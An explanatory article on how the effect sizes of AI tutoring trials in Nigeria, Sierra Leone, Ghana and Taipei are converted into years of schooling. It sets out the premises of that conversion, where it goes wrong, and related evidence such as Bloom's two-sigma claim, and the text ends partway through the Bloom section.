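# Converting the effects of AI tutoring trials into years of schooling

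## From effect size to years of schooling

Researchers who test an education programme usually report its effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. Few people outside the field have a feel for that unit, so researchers and others who write about their work often restate the effect as time spent in school. For example, in a 2024 trial in Nigeria, secondary-school students practised English with an AI chatbot after school. The World Bank's blog post about the trial, *From chalkboards to chatbots*, described the result as "nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks". The full paper, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), converted an effect of 0.31 standard deviations to two years.

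The practice of converting learning gains into years of schooling is older than AI tutoring. *The time trap* (Betebenner and DePascale, 2024), a critique of "years of learning" in American state test reports, describes it as long dormant until the pandemic, when there was a demand to explain learning loss to people without statistical training. The conversion is a single division, but both numbers in it need explaining.

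### Standard deviation and effect size

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely a group's scores are spread around their average. If five students score 35, 45, 50, 55 and 65 on a test marked out of 100, their average is 50 and their distances from it are 15, 5, 0, 5 and 15 points. The squares of those distances (225, 25, 0, 25 and 225) average 100, and the SD is the square root of that, 10 points. (When averaging the squares, statisticians often divide by one less than the number of students, which hardly matters in a trial with hundreds of them.) In a large group with a bell-shaped spread of scores, about two-thirds of the students fall within one SD of the average, which is between 40 and 60 if the average and SD are the same as in this example.

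Now suppose that several hundred students sit this test, half of them after a tutoring programme. Those without tutoring, the control group, average 50. The tutored students, the treated group, average 53. With an SD of 10, the effect size is

(53 − 50) ÷ 10 = 0.3 SD.

An effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (SD) of scores. A student in the middle of the control group who gained 0.3 SD would move from the 50th percentile of that group to about the 62nd.

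Dividing by the SD puts results from different tests on a common scale. A 10-point gain on a reading test with an SD of 40, an example from Lipsey, Puzio and colleagues (2012) in *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*, is an effect of 0.25 SD, which is smaller than the effect of the 3-point gain in the invented trial. But dividing by the SD also makes the effect size depend on how spread out the scores are, as well as on what students learned. If the SD in the invented trial had been 5, the same 3-point gain would have been an effect of 0.6 SD. With an SD of 15, it would have been 0.2 SD. The effect size therefore depends on which students' scores are used to calculate the SD. Researchers call these students the reference group. It is most often the control group, but not always, as Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion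 of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*. Lipsey and colleagues, for instance, pool both groups in their example.

In practice researchers rarely just subtract one average from another. A common procedure is to rescale every score first, by subtracting the average and dividing by the SD, so that a student with 65 points in the example gets 1.5. They then fit an equation of roughly this form:

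rescaled score = constant + *a* × earlier exam score + *b* × assigned to the programme + school effect + error

The effect size, *b*, is the difference in results between treated and control students after adjusting for their earlier results and the school they attend. De Simone and colleagues obtained their effect size of 0.31 from a similar equation.

### Random assignment and intent-to-treat

The difference in scores between tutored and untutored students measures the effect of tutoring only if the two groups would have scored alike without it. If students choose whether to take part, this is probably not the case, because those who sign up for extra lessons may be keener, or further behind, than those who don't. A randomized controlled trial (RCT) is an experiment that avoids this problem by assigning students to the programme at random. With enough students, the two groups closely resemble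 each other in ability, motivation and family background, and in characteristics that nobody measured. The difference in their scores at the end then reflects the effect of the programme, plus any chance differences between the groups. The Nigerian trial held a lottery among students who had volunteered, and those who lost it continued with their normal lessons.

Control students also learn during a trial. If both groups in the invented example had started with an average of 48, the control students would have gained 2 points and the treated students 5, so the effect would be the 3-point difference. Strictly, "two years in six weeks" means two years of learning beyond what the control students learned in the same six weeks.

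The effect size also depends on how many of the students who win a place attend. Suppose a quarter of the treated group never attend and gain nothing, while the others gain 4 points each. The average gain across everyone with a place is 3 points, or 0.3 SD. This is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a programme, whether or not the student attended. The effect on those who attended was larger, at 0.4 SD.

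The intent-to-treat effect counts all students offered the programme, including those who stayed away. Comparing only the attenders with the whole control group would bring back the self-selection that the lottery removed, because students who attend tend to differ from those who do not. In the Nigerian trial, for example, students with better earlier exam results came to more sessions. The intent-to-treat effect is also more useful to a school deciding whether to offer the programme, since some of its own students will stay away too. The Nigerian 0.31 is an intent-to-treat effect, with attendance averaging about 72 percent.

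### Dividing by a year of learning

A reader can't tell from the effect size alone whether 0.3 SD is a lot. Lipsey and colleagues remark that an effect size has very little more inherent meaning than the raw difference in points. The best-known labels come from the statistician Jacob Cohen, who called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, based on a general impression of the social and behavioural sciences. Lipsey and colleagues consider those labels misleading for education, where effects on standardized reading and mathematics tests rarely reach 0.30, and they count 0.25 as large. Evans and Yuan (2019) write in *Equivalent Years of Schooling* that a gain of 0.2 SD means "not much" to most people, from a finance minister to a rural parent. They therefore compared the gain with what students normally learn in a year.

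The formula is

years of schooling = effect size ÷ annual benchmark,

where the annual benchmark is the number of standard deviations a typical student is taken to gain in one year. With an effect of 0.3 SD and a benchmark of 0.15 SD a year, a figure at the low end of the range that Evans and Yuan estimated from adults' reading scores,

0.3 ÷ 0.15 = 2 years.

Some authors give the benchmark as the number of years it takes to gain one SD, and multiply the effect size by it. A benchmark of 0.15 SD a year is about 6.7 years per SD, so this gives the same answer as dividing by 0.15.

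The calculation divides the effect by the amount students learn in a year, just as dividing a distance by a speed gives a travel time. The length of the programme is not part of it, so a programme that needed three years to raise scores by 0.3 SD would also come out at two years of schooling. The words "in just six weeks" are a separate fact that the writer adds to the result. The benchmark is what Evans and Yuan call "business-as-usual" schooling, meaning the schools a country has now, so the less students learn there in a year, the more years any given effect converts into. Where students learn very little, a modest gain can equal a long time at school. That may be a fair description of the schools, but it is easy to mistake for a description of the programme.

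### The premises of the conversion

The trial's finding is that students with a place in the programme scored 0.3 SD higher than students without one. To conclude that they gained two years of schooling, one has to accept five further things:

1. The trial's test measures what a school year teaches.
2. An SD in the trial is the same amount of learning as an SD in the benchmark.
3. A year of schooling adds a known and steady number of SDs.
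4. A gain made in weeks is worth what a gain made over a year is worth.
5. The trial's estimate is close to the true effect.

Advocates of the method have acknowledged that some of these premises may not hold. A World Bank blog post introducing Evans and Yuan's metric warned that gains may disappear, that the tests in trials often differ from the test used for the benchmark, and that the benchmark uses data from only five countries.

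Suppose premise 1 is false because the test covers only the topics that the programme taught, which make up a sixth of the year's syllabus. Treated students might then be 3 points ahead on that sixth and level with everyone else on the rest, so they would be half a point ahead on an exam covering the whole year. If that exam also had an SD of 10, the effect would be 0.05 SD, or four months of schooling at the same benchmark. The test might also cover things that school does not teach at all, in which case part of the gain has no equivalent in school years. Even a perfect test of one subject supports a claim only about years of schooling in that subject.

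Premise 2 is that an SD represents the same amount of learning in the trial as in the benchmark. *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently* (Angrist, Evans and colleagues, 2023) points out that comparing studies in SDs assumes that the gap between the median student and the 66th-percentile student is the same amount of learning in a fourth-grade mathematics class in Kenya as in a twelfth-grade history class in Peru. If the premise is false, the formula mixes units, like dividing a distance in miles by a speed in kilometres per hour. Suppose the trial's students are similar to one another and have an SD of 10 points, while the benchmark's more mixed population would have an SD of 20 on the same test. The 3-point gain is 0.3 SD for the trial's students but 0.15 SD for the benchmark population, so using the benchmark's SD throughout cuts the estimate from two years to one.

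Premise 3 can fail either because the yearly gain is not known accurately or because it is not steady. A programme with an effect of 0.3 SD was worth one year if a year of school adds 0.3 SD, but only half a year if it adds 0.6 SD. This error is easy to fix, since anyone with a better benchmark can redo the division. Unsteady growth is harder to correct for. If students learn much more in their first years of school than in their last, a single average benchmark will overstate the value of a programme for young children and understate it for older ones, and "two years" will mean different amounts of learning depending on where in school the two years fall. Using a separate benchmark for each grade solves part of this problem, but the converted figure becomes enormous where annual growth is close to zero. A gain of 0.3 SD would convert to 30 years at a grade in which students typically gain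 0.01 SD.

The programme's six-week length matters for premise 4 because a student can learn something for a test in July and forget it by October. If half of the 0.3 SD gain has gone by the following school year, the rest is worth one year of schooling at the benchmark of 0.15 SD. If all of it has gone, the programme gave students a temporary advantage that doesn't correspond to any amount of ordinary schooling. A test taken in the last week could also understate the gain, since students who have learned how to study with a chatbot might keep pulling ahead after the sessions end. Evans and Yuan similarly state that their estimates of future earnings hold only if the learning lasts.

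Premise 5 is about the numerator, the effect estimated by the trial. This estimate can differ from the true effect because of chance, because some students never sat the final test, or because readers hear only about the trials that turned out well. The conversion enlarges any error. At 0.15 SD a year, each hundredth of an SD is worth about three and a half weeks, so an estimate that is too high by 0.05 SD, which would look minor in a results table, adds four months to the headline figure.

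Errors in different premises also multiply, because the answer is the effect size divided by the benchmark for a year of schooling. Suppose a trial found an effect of 0.3 SD and the calculation used a benchmark of 0.15 SD a year, giving two years. If the true effect were 0.2 SD and the true benchmark 0.3 SD a year, the correct answer would be eight months. Errors can also offset each other. If the true effect and benchmark were both half the values used, the answer would still be two years.

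## AI tutoring trials reported in years of schooling

Researchers have converted the results of at least four AI tutoring trials, in Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Ghana and Taiwan, into time at school. The published conversions range from six months to two and a half years. All four teams randomly assigned students, classrooms or whole schools. The teams did not all use the same annual benchmark, and one used no outside benchmark, so the trial with the largest effect in standard deviations does not have the largest effect in years.

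### English with Copilot in Nigeria

De Simone and colleagues ran their trial in June and July 2024 in nine public secondary schools in Benin City that they picked for their computer labs. All first-year senior secondary students, who are typically 15, could sign up, and 52 percent did. A lottery assigned 657 of these volunteers to the programme and 671 to the control group.

Students with a place could attend twelve 90-minute after-school sessions, two a week. They worked in pairs at a shared computer, using Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time. The first session introduced Copilot and its risks, including made-up answers, and each later session covered one topic from the English curriculum. A teacher gave them an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor and not just give answers, then walked around the room keeping the pairs on task. Power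 cuts and internet failures were common, and many students had trouble creating accounts in the first weeks.

A student who attended every session got 18 hours of supervised English practice that control students did not. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the chatbot, the teachers, the prompts and the extra time. De Simone and colleagues doubt that extra time with teachers explains the result, because human tutoring tends to do little unless the groups are very small. But the trial had no third group that spent the same hours without a chatbot, and they suggest adding such groups in future trials.

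At the end both groups took a paper test, mostly on English but with some questions on AI and digital skills. Students with a place scored 0.31 SD higher on the whole test. The main outcome was the score on the English questions, where the effect was 0.24 SD. The effect was 0.31 SD on AI knowledge, 0.14 SD on digital skills and 0.21 SD on the schools' own end-of-term English exam. All but the digital skills result were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, meaning chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

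### From 0.31 SD to two years

For the conversion, De Simone and colleagues follow Evans and Yuan's method. They equate the English effect, 0.238 SD before rounding, with 1.5 years of ordinary schooling in Nigeria, and the effect on the whole test with 2 years. They do not state the benchmark beside these figures, but anyone can recover it by dividing the years by the effects:

1.5 ÷ 0.238 = 6.3 years per SD

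2 ÷ 0.31 = 6.5 years per SD

The two answers differ because the published years are rounded. The paper's cost figures help to show which is closer. The programme cost about $48 per student and, by the paper's estimate, produced 3.2 equivalent years of schooling per $100. That is 1.54 years per student, and 1.54 ÷ 0.238 is again about 6.5. Multiplying the effects by 6.5 gives 1.55 years for English and 2.02 years for the whole test.

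A rate of 6.5 years per SD equals about 0.154 SD per year, near the bottom of Evans and Yuan's range of 0.15 to 0.21. At the top of that range, the English effect would be 1.1 years and the whole-test effect 1.5. The phrase "1.5 to 2 years" gives the results for these two outcomes at a single benchmark, not a margin of uncertainty. The two-year figure is for the whole test, which includes questions about AI and digital skills. De Simone and colleagues use the English figure for the rest of their cost analysis because the programme set out to teach English. They did not convert the effect on the schools' own exam, which would be 1.3 years at 6.5 years per SD.

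They also report the English result in learning-adjusted years of schooling (LAYS), which measure learning against a high-performing school system. The result equals 0.3 LAYS if the effect lasts one year, and 0.9 if it lasts through the students' three remaining years of school.

### Missing scores and one large school

Only 64 percent of the students with a place (422 of 657) and 50 percent of the control students (337 of 671) took the final test. The main analysis covers only 654 students, fewer than half of those in the lottery, probably because it also requires each student's score on an earlier exam.

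The lottery made the original groups comparable, but the students who took the test may not have been. The estimated effect is too high if treated students who had struggled with the sessions stayed away. It could also be too low if the half of the control group who came to a test for a programme they had not attended were unusually diligent. Among those tested, the treated students had done slightly better on both earlier exams, by 0.13 and 0.10 SD. Chance could explain differences of that size, and the analysis adjusts for the second exam.

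De Simone and colleagues offer two checks. The first, known as Lee bounds, discards scores from the group with the higher share of students tested until the two groups' shares are equal. Discarding the highest scores gives a lower limit of 0.255 SD for the effect on the whole test, and discarding the lowest gives an upper limit of 0.327 SD.

That range is surprisingly narrow. Getting from 64 percent to 50 percent means discarding about 22 percent of the treated students' scores. If scores follow a bell curve, dropping the top 22 percent lowers the group's average by nearly 0.4 SD, which is more than the entire effect. The paper reports using each student's school to tighten the limits, but this would not normally make so much difference. The calculation may have started from a smaller group of students with fewer missing scores, but the paper does not specify this, so the limits are only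 weak reassurance.

De Simone and colleagues' second check gives more weight to tested students who resemble the missing ones in sex, school and earlier exam results. It lowers the effect on the whole test from 0.31 to 0.27 SD, on English from 0.24 to 0.19 SD, and on the schools' own exam from 0.21 to 0.13 SD. They describe the results as largely unchanged, and all three remain statistically significant. At 6.5 years per SD, though, the English effect drops from 1.5 years to 1.3, and the school exam effect from 1.3 years to 0.9. Reweighting also cannot correct for differences the researchers did not record, such as motivation.

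The result also depends heavily on one school. When the researchers repeated the analysis nine times, leaving out a different school each time, the effect ranged from 0.16 to 0.36 SD. Leaving out Idia College, the largest school in the trial, gave the lowest estimate, which was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. De Simone and colleagues attribute this to lost statistical power, since the school supplied about a third of the students. A smaller sample widens the margin of error, but it gives no reason to expect the estimate itself to halve. For the average to fall that far, the effect at Idia College must have been around 0.6 SD, about four times the average at the other eight schools. Leaving out Idia College therefore reduces the headline effect from two years of schooling to one.

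More than three-quarters of the tested students were girls, and the estimated effect on boys was close to zero (−0.04 SD). De Simone and colleagues advise caution in comparing girls and boys, because a girls-only school with weak earlier results seems to have influenced the comparison.

Another flaw in the trial probably made the estimate too low. Some teachers were unwilling to turn control students away from the sessions, especially in the first weeks, so part of the control group also practised with Copilot. Control students may also have learned something from classmates in the programme. Both would narrow the gap between the groups, and the authors call their estimates conservative partly for this reason. They may be right about the size of this effect, but the doubts about missing scores remain.

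### Gemini in mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reported the next large conversion, from a trial that the company ran with Fab AI, an education technology organisation. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8, in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms to use Google's chatbot, Gemini, in a mode called Guided Learning, in which it mostly asks students questions and seldom gives them solutions.

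Treated classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks between October and December 2025. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Control classes had four ordinary lessons a week. Unlike in Nigeria, the Gemini sessions replaced normal teaching, so extra hours of mathematics cannot explain the result. Teachers in both groups had also attended the same day of training before anyone knew which classrooms would get Gemini.

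Google had asked for 12 hours of use over the eight weeks, and 69 percent of students in the treated classes reached that total. The intent-to-treat effect on mathematics scores was 0.258 SD. The confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, was wide, from 0.027 to 0.488 SD.

Missing scores are much less of a problem here than in Nigeria. Of the students who took the first test, 93 percent in treated classes and 91 percent in control classes also took the last one, which left 1,423 students for the main analysis. The treated classes started about 0.17 SD behind, and the estimated effect depends on how one adjusts for that gap. Comparing final scores without any adjustment gives 0.216 SD, which is not statistically significant. The main analysis adjusts for each student's first score. A third method compares how much each group improved and gives 0.317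 SD.

Google reports that a gain of 0.258 SD "reflects roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning progress" when compared with typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. It does not show the calculation and gives as its source a 2022 article by Evans and Yuan on effect sizes in international education research. Both figures follow from the range in their 2019 paper:

0.258 ÷ 0.21 = 1.2 years

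0.258 ÷ 0.15 = 1.7 years

Here the range reflects uncertainty about the benchmark but not about the effect. The same benchmarks would give between 1.0 and 2.1 years with the other two ways of allowing for the starting gap.

The effect also differed greatly between grades. In grade 8 it was about 0.35 SD, which converts to between 1.7 and 2.3 years. In grade 7 it was −0.08 SD, so the treated classes did slightly worse than the control classes, by the equivalent of four to six months. Only 16 of the 48 classrooms were in grade 7, so the negative result may not be reliable, but the overall figure of 1.2 to 1.7 years doesn't show that one of the two grades had no measured benefit. Students who started with stronger mathematics also gained more. The estimated effect was about 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above the average and about 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD below it.

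Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind repeats the 1.2 to 1.7 years in a blog post, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026), and adds that students in classes that reached 12 hours of use made roughly 1.8 to 2.5 years of progress. The higher range comes from dividing 0.380 SD, Google's estimate of the effect of completing 12 hours, by 0.21 and 0.15.

The 0.380 SD comes from scaling up the effect on all treated students, not from comparing those classes directly with the control group. The scaling assumes that the whole benefit went to the 69 percent who reached 12 hours. Dividing 0.258 by 0.69 gives 0.37, close to the published figure. Under this assumption, a student who used Gemini for 11 hours gained nothing. That is hard to believe, and it conflicts with another estimate in Google's report, that each hour of use added 0.016 SD. At that rate, 12 hours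 would add 0.19 SD, about half the published figure, or between 0.9 and 1.3 years at the same benchmarks.

Google describes this trial as the first in a series across several countries, and Ghahramani writes that more are under way.

### An extra year of mathematics in Ghana

An earlier trial in Ghana had a larger effect than either of these, but it was converted into fewer years of schooling. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial of Rori, a mathematics tutor that students message on WhatsApp. Rising Academies, the school network that created Rori, also ran all 11 schools in the trial and employed one of the authors. Five randomly selected schools gave students a phone to use Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall. The other six did not use Rori. Students in grades 3 to 8 took the same 35-question test in early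 February and late August 2023.

Control students improved by 2.12 points between the two tests, and students with Rori improved by 5.13. The 3.01-point difference was an effect of 0.36 SD, which Henkel and colleagues call approximately equivalent to an extra year of learning.

Henkel and colleagues compared the effect with the control group's own progress instead of using Evans and Yuan's benchmark. The extra 3.01 points were about 1.4 times the 2.12 points that control students gained over most of a year, so they suggest that Rori might be worth a year of schooling or more. This approach has advantages, since both numbers come from the same test and from similar children. But Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that part of the control group's gain may come from seeing the same questions twice. If so, ordinary schooling added less than 2.12 points.

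The method also gives implausible results when the control group barely improves. In Sierra Leone, control classes gained only 0.007 SD between the first and last tests. The effect of Gemini was about 37 times as large, which would make eight weeks with Gemini worth about 37 terms of school.

Under the benchmarks that Google used, the Ghanaian effect would equal between 1.7 and 2.4 years of schooling. Henkel and colleagues cite similar conversions in their review of earlier research, where they describe an effect of 0.28 SD from another programme as equal to 1.5 additional years of schooling, and one of 0.47 SD as about 2.5 years. At that rate, their own result would equal 1.9 years.

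The published statistics understate the uncertainty of the effect. Henkel and colleagues tested for significance as if each of the 477 students had been randomly assigned individually, but the trial randomly assigned 11 whole schools. Students at one school share a head and teachers, so an unusually good year at one or two of the five Rori schools could have produced much of the gap. A test that allowed for this would have a wider margin of error. Also, a quarter of the 637 students who took the first test missed the second, about 30 percent in the Rori schools and 20 percent in the control schools.

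Larger studies of Rori should give a firmer answer. J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* describes a planned study of 24 schools, including government schools and private schools outside the Rising Academies network. (J-PAL is a research centre that specializes in randomized trials of social programmes.) J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a planned trial with about 8,100 students in 45 schools.

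### Six to nine months of programming in Taipei

The Taiwanese trial tested something narrower, because every student in it had an AI tutor. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students watched the same lectures and could ask the same chatbot for help with practice problems. Half got the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the rest, an algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem based on the student's attempts so far and conversations with the chatbot.

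Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam that they took without any devices. Chung and colleagues equate this with six to nine months of additional schooling "by some estimates", and they explain the choice of benchmark in a footnote. Evans and Yuan's general range of 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year would have given about nine to twelve months. Chung and colleagues judged that Taiwan has more in common with higher-performing systems such as those of the United States and Finland, where they put annual growth at 0.20 to 0.30 SD:

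0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.5 years, or six months

0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75 years, or nine months

This was a cautious choice, since the faster benchmark makes the result look smaller. Neither benchmark measures how much programming students learn in a year, and Chung and colleagues accept that the figures may differ between subjects. Angel Chung, the lead author, told the American education news outlet The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

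The months measure what the adaptive sequence added for students who already had the chatbot and the course, not the benefit of having an AI tutor. The sequence seems to have worked mainly by getting students to practise for longer. According to The Hechinger Report, students with the adaptive sequence spent about an hour on each module, while the other group spent half an hour or less.

Chung and colleagues analysed 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. Following a preregistered plan, they left out 94 who did not take the exam and 29 whom exam staff had flagged for cheating. They also left out 154 final-year students on a faster version of the course, because technical delays meant the algorithm ran for only about half of it. The share of students left out was almost identical in the two groups, at 26.7 and 26.2 percent, so the exclusions are unlikely to have distorted the comparison.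 Including the final-year students lowers the effect to 0.114 SD, which is not significant at the 5 percent level and converts to about five to seven months of schooling.

The average again combines very different effects. Beginners gained 0.215 SD from the adaptive sequence, or about nine to thirteen months of schooling by the authors' benchmark. Students who already knew some Python gained 0.008 SD, or less than a month. All the students had volunteered for the course, which could strengthen their college applications, and many were highly motivated.

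### The four trials at the same benchmark

The last column of this table converts the effects of all four trials with one benchmark, Evans and Yuan's general range of 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year. This separates differences in the trials' effects from differences in the original conversions.

| Trial | Time between start and final test | Effect (SD) | Published conversion | Years at 0.15–0.21 SD a year |
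|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English questions | 6 weeks | 0.24 | 1.5 years | 1.1–1.6 |
| Nigeria, whole test | 6 weeks | 0.31 | 2 years | 1.5–2.1 |
| Sierra Leone, mathematics | 8 weeks | 0.26 | 1.2–1.7 years | 1.2–1.7 |
| Ghana, mathematics | about 7 months | 0.36 | about 1 year | 1.7–2.4 |
| Taipei, programming | 5 months | 0.15 | 6–9 months | 0.7–1.0 |

When the results are converted with a common benchmark, Ghana's moves from one of the smallest to the largest, and Taipei's grows to as much as a full year. The English results in Nigeria and the mathematics results in Sierra Leone differ somewhat as published but are nearly the same after conversion. The common benchmark does not make the figures correct, because students in Taipei and Benin City learn at different paces, but it does show that ranking the programmes by their published years gives the wrong order.

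A much longer trial in the United States found a much smaller effect. *One Click Away* studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, over two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students used it during remedial mathematics sessions that were already part of their school day. Assignment to the programme raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, which would be two to five months of extra schooling at the benchmark that Chung and colleagues chose for high-performing systems. For students who took part actively for a full year, the estimated effect was up to 0.14 SD, or about six to eight months at the same benchmark.

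## What the test covers and how widely its scores spread

The effects in the table come from tests as different as a multiple-choice English paper and a written programming exam. Research on education trials gives reasons to doubt that such tests all measure what a school year teaches, or that an SD is the same amount of learning on each. It also gives some idea of how large the errors can be.

### Researcher-made and independent tests

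Researchers running a trial can write their own test, which may focus on the topics the programme taught, or use an existing one, such as a national exam, that also covers many other topics.

Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education*, compared 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes. Effects were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. They were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, so some of the gap between tests might be due to trial size if trials that use their own tests tend to be smaller.

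Wolf and Harbatkin (2023), in *Making Sense of Effect Sizes*, examined that possibility using studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's service for reviewing education research. Their data covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes, according to a summary by EdCentral. Effects were larger on tests whose makers might have had a stake in the programme than on other tests, and differences in the quality of the studies, the programmes or the students did not explain the gap. They concluded that the two kinds of test overlap only minimally in what they measure. Under the Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2023), reviewers assess whether literacy and mathematics tests are independent.

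The newest estimate of the gap is smaller. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, analysed students' answers to individual questions in 32 randomized trials, which supplied 54 effect sizes. The average effect was 0.10 SD on independent tests and 0.14 SD higher on researcher-made ones. This estimate is not very stable, since the gap was 0.24 SD in an earlier version of the paper based on 45 effect sizes. Most of the trials supplied data from only one kind of test, so the comparison is largely between different programmes. Wolf and Harbatkin's finding of a 0.24 to 0.32 SD gap within single studies is stronger evidence about the tests themselves, because the same students took both kinds of test after the same programme.

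In Gilbert and Soland's data, gains can also be uneven within a single test. One American vocabulary trial had an average effect of about 0.5 SD, but an effect of more than 3 SD on the word "settle". The lessons reportedly did not teach that word directly, so teaching to the test can't fully explain such large effects.

Evans and Yuan's range is 0.15 to 0.21 SD per year of schooling. At that rate, a gap of 0.14 SD converts to eight to eleven months of schooling, and a gap of 0.24 to 0.32 SD converts to between one and two years. The choice of test can therefore change the result by as much as the published effect of some AI tutors.

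Researcher-made tests can be useful because an independent test may have too few questions on what a programme taught to detect a real effect, as Gilbert and Soland point out. A school that wants to know whether its fractions lessons work should probably set a fractions test. But a claim about years of schooling covers everything students would have learned in the subject over those years, and a broad test comes closer to measuring that.

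### The tests in the AI trials

A test can also favour the treated group, no matter who wrote it, if it covers material that only that group studied. Slavin and Madden (2011), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, found much larger effects on such tests than on tests of material that both groups studied, in every comparison they made. They recommend that reviewers leave out results from such tests, or at least report them separately.

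The Nigerian test included questions about AI, which count towards the two-year figure. Ordinary schooling in Nigeria may teach hardly anything about chatbots, and if it teaches nothing, no number of extra school years would produce the 0.31 SD gain on those questions.

The effect on the whole test was also 0.31 SD, although the effects on English and digital skills were smaller. One would expect the overall figure to fall between the highest and lowest of the three. It probably didn't because longer tests tend to give larger effect sizes. Simpson (2017) explains why in *The misdirection of public policy*, a critique of how governments use effect sizes. Lucky guesses and careless mistakes partly cancel out over many questions, so students' average scores spread less, while the difference between the groups stays the same. In Simpson's simulation of a fairly reliable test, going from one question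 to twenty more than doubled the effect size without any change in what students knew. Combining three topics in one score can have a similar result.

The effect size also depends on how the test is scored. For the 0.31 SD result, De Simone and colleagues weighted each question by how difficult the test's designers expected it to be. When they instead scored the same answers with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty from students' actual answers, the effect fell to 0.26 SD. At the paper's rate of about 6.5 years per SD, this would lower the headline figure from 2 years to 1.7.

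The English questions are better suited to the conversion. Experts wrote them from the national curriculum, and the sessions followed topics students were also studying in their regular classes. But the questions covered only the part of the curriculum for those weeks, which is much less than a year of English.

The end-of-term English exam is the strongest evidence that the test was not too narrow. The schools ran this exam, and it covered more than the programme did. (De Simone and colleagues say in one place that it covered the whole year and in another that it covered the term.) The effect on the exam was 0.21 SD, compared with 0.24 SD on the researchers' own English questions. If those questions had inflated the effect as much as researcher-made tests usually do, the exam result should have been closer to 0.12 SD. The students therefore seem to have learned some English that was useful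 beyond the trial's own test. The evidence is weaker after reweighting for students who missed the final test, which gives effects of 0.19 SD on the English questions and 0.13 SD on the exam.

An outside body wrote the mathematics test in Sierra Leone, which removes the worry that Google fitted the questions to its own product. But an independent test can still be too narrow to represent a year of mathematics. For this reason, Wolf and Harbatkin put independent tests of a whole subject and independent tests of a single part of it in separate categories.

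The exam in Taipei covered a Python course that both groups had taken, so the students with the adaptive sequence had no advantage in content. But a Python course differs from what an ordinary school year teaches.

### A single physics lesson at Harvard

A narrow test can produce absurd conversions even when it favours neither group. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested Harvard undergraduates on the content of a physics lesson they had studied either at home with an AI tutor or in an active-learning class, where students work on problems together and hear little lecturing. Students scored an estimated 0.73 to 1.3 SD higher after the AI lesson.

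This effect converts to more years of schooling than a student can gain from one lesson. At 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year, the faster benchmark that Chung and colleagues chose for Taiwan, it equals about 2.5 to 6.5 years. At Evans and Yuan's slower range, it equals about 3.5 to nearly 9 years.

The conversion fails here even though the experiment is sound. Students start the lesson knowing little about its topic and learn a good deal, so whether they are in the class or with the AI tutor, their scores on a test of that topic can rise by a large part of an SD in about an hour. The annual benchmarks come from broad tests, on which a single lesson makes almost no difference. Dividing the trial's effect by an annual benchmark therefore compares progress on one topic with progress across a subject.

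Ordinary teaching of the same topic is a fairer comparison. Kestin and colleagues found that the median gain with the AI tutor was more than double the gain in class, so the extra learning was worth a little more than one additional class on the topic. That is an impressive result for a single session, but it amounts to hours of schooling rather than years.

The tests in the Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials covered several weeks of material, which is more than a single lesson but less than a school year. Their conversions probably contain the same error, but a smaller one.

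### Bloom's two sigma

The best-known figure in tutoring research also comes from short courses and narrow tests. In 1984 Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, wrote that one-to-one tutoring could raise achievement by two SDs, or "two sigma", after the Greek letter for the SD. A gain that large would take a student from the 50th percentile to the 98th. Bloom challenged researchers to find a cheaper way to get the same result. De Simone and colleagues present the figure as an established finding and ask whether chatbots can help meet the challenge.

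In *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024), Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs at the University of Texas, traces the two-sigma figure to the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned children to ordinary whole-class teaching, to tutoring, or to "mastery learning", which combined class teaching with quizzes and individual feedback. Fourth and fifth graders studied probability, and eighth graders studied cartography. Anania and Burke chose these topics because they were new to the children, which makes a large effect easier to produce. After three weeks, the tutored students scored about two SDs higher than the whole-class group on a test of the material.

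Von Hippel found that the experiments were small but well designed, though he had expected poor ones. They tested tutoring combined with extra help and second quizzes. Tutored students who scored below 80 percent on a quiz in Anania's study, or 90 percent in Burke's, got help with their mistakes and then took a second quiz. In the third week of Anania's experiment, their scores rose by 30 percentage points between the two quizzes. According to Burke, the extra work added about an hour of instruction a week. The mastery-learning group, which had quizzes and feedback but no tutor, beat the whole-class group by about 1.1 SD. That leaves roughly 0.9 SD of the tutored group's advantage for everything else about the tutoring, including the special training that only the tutors received.

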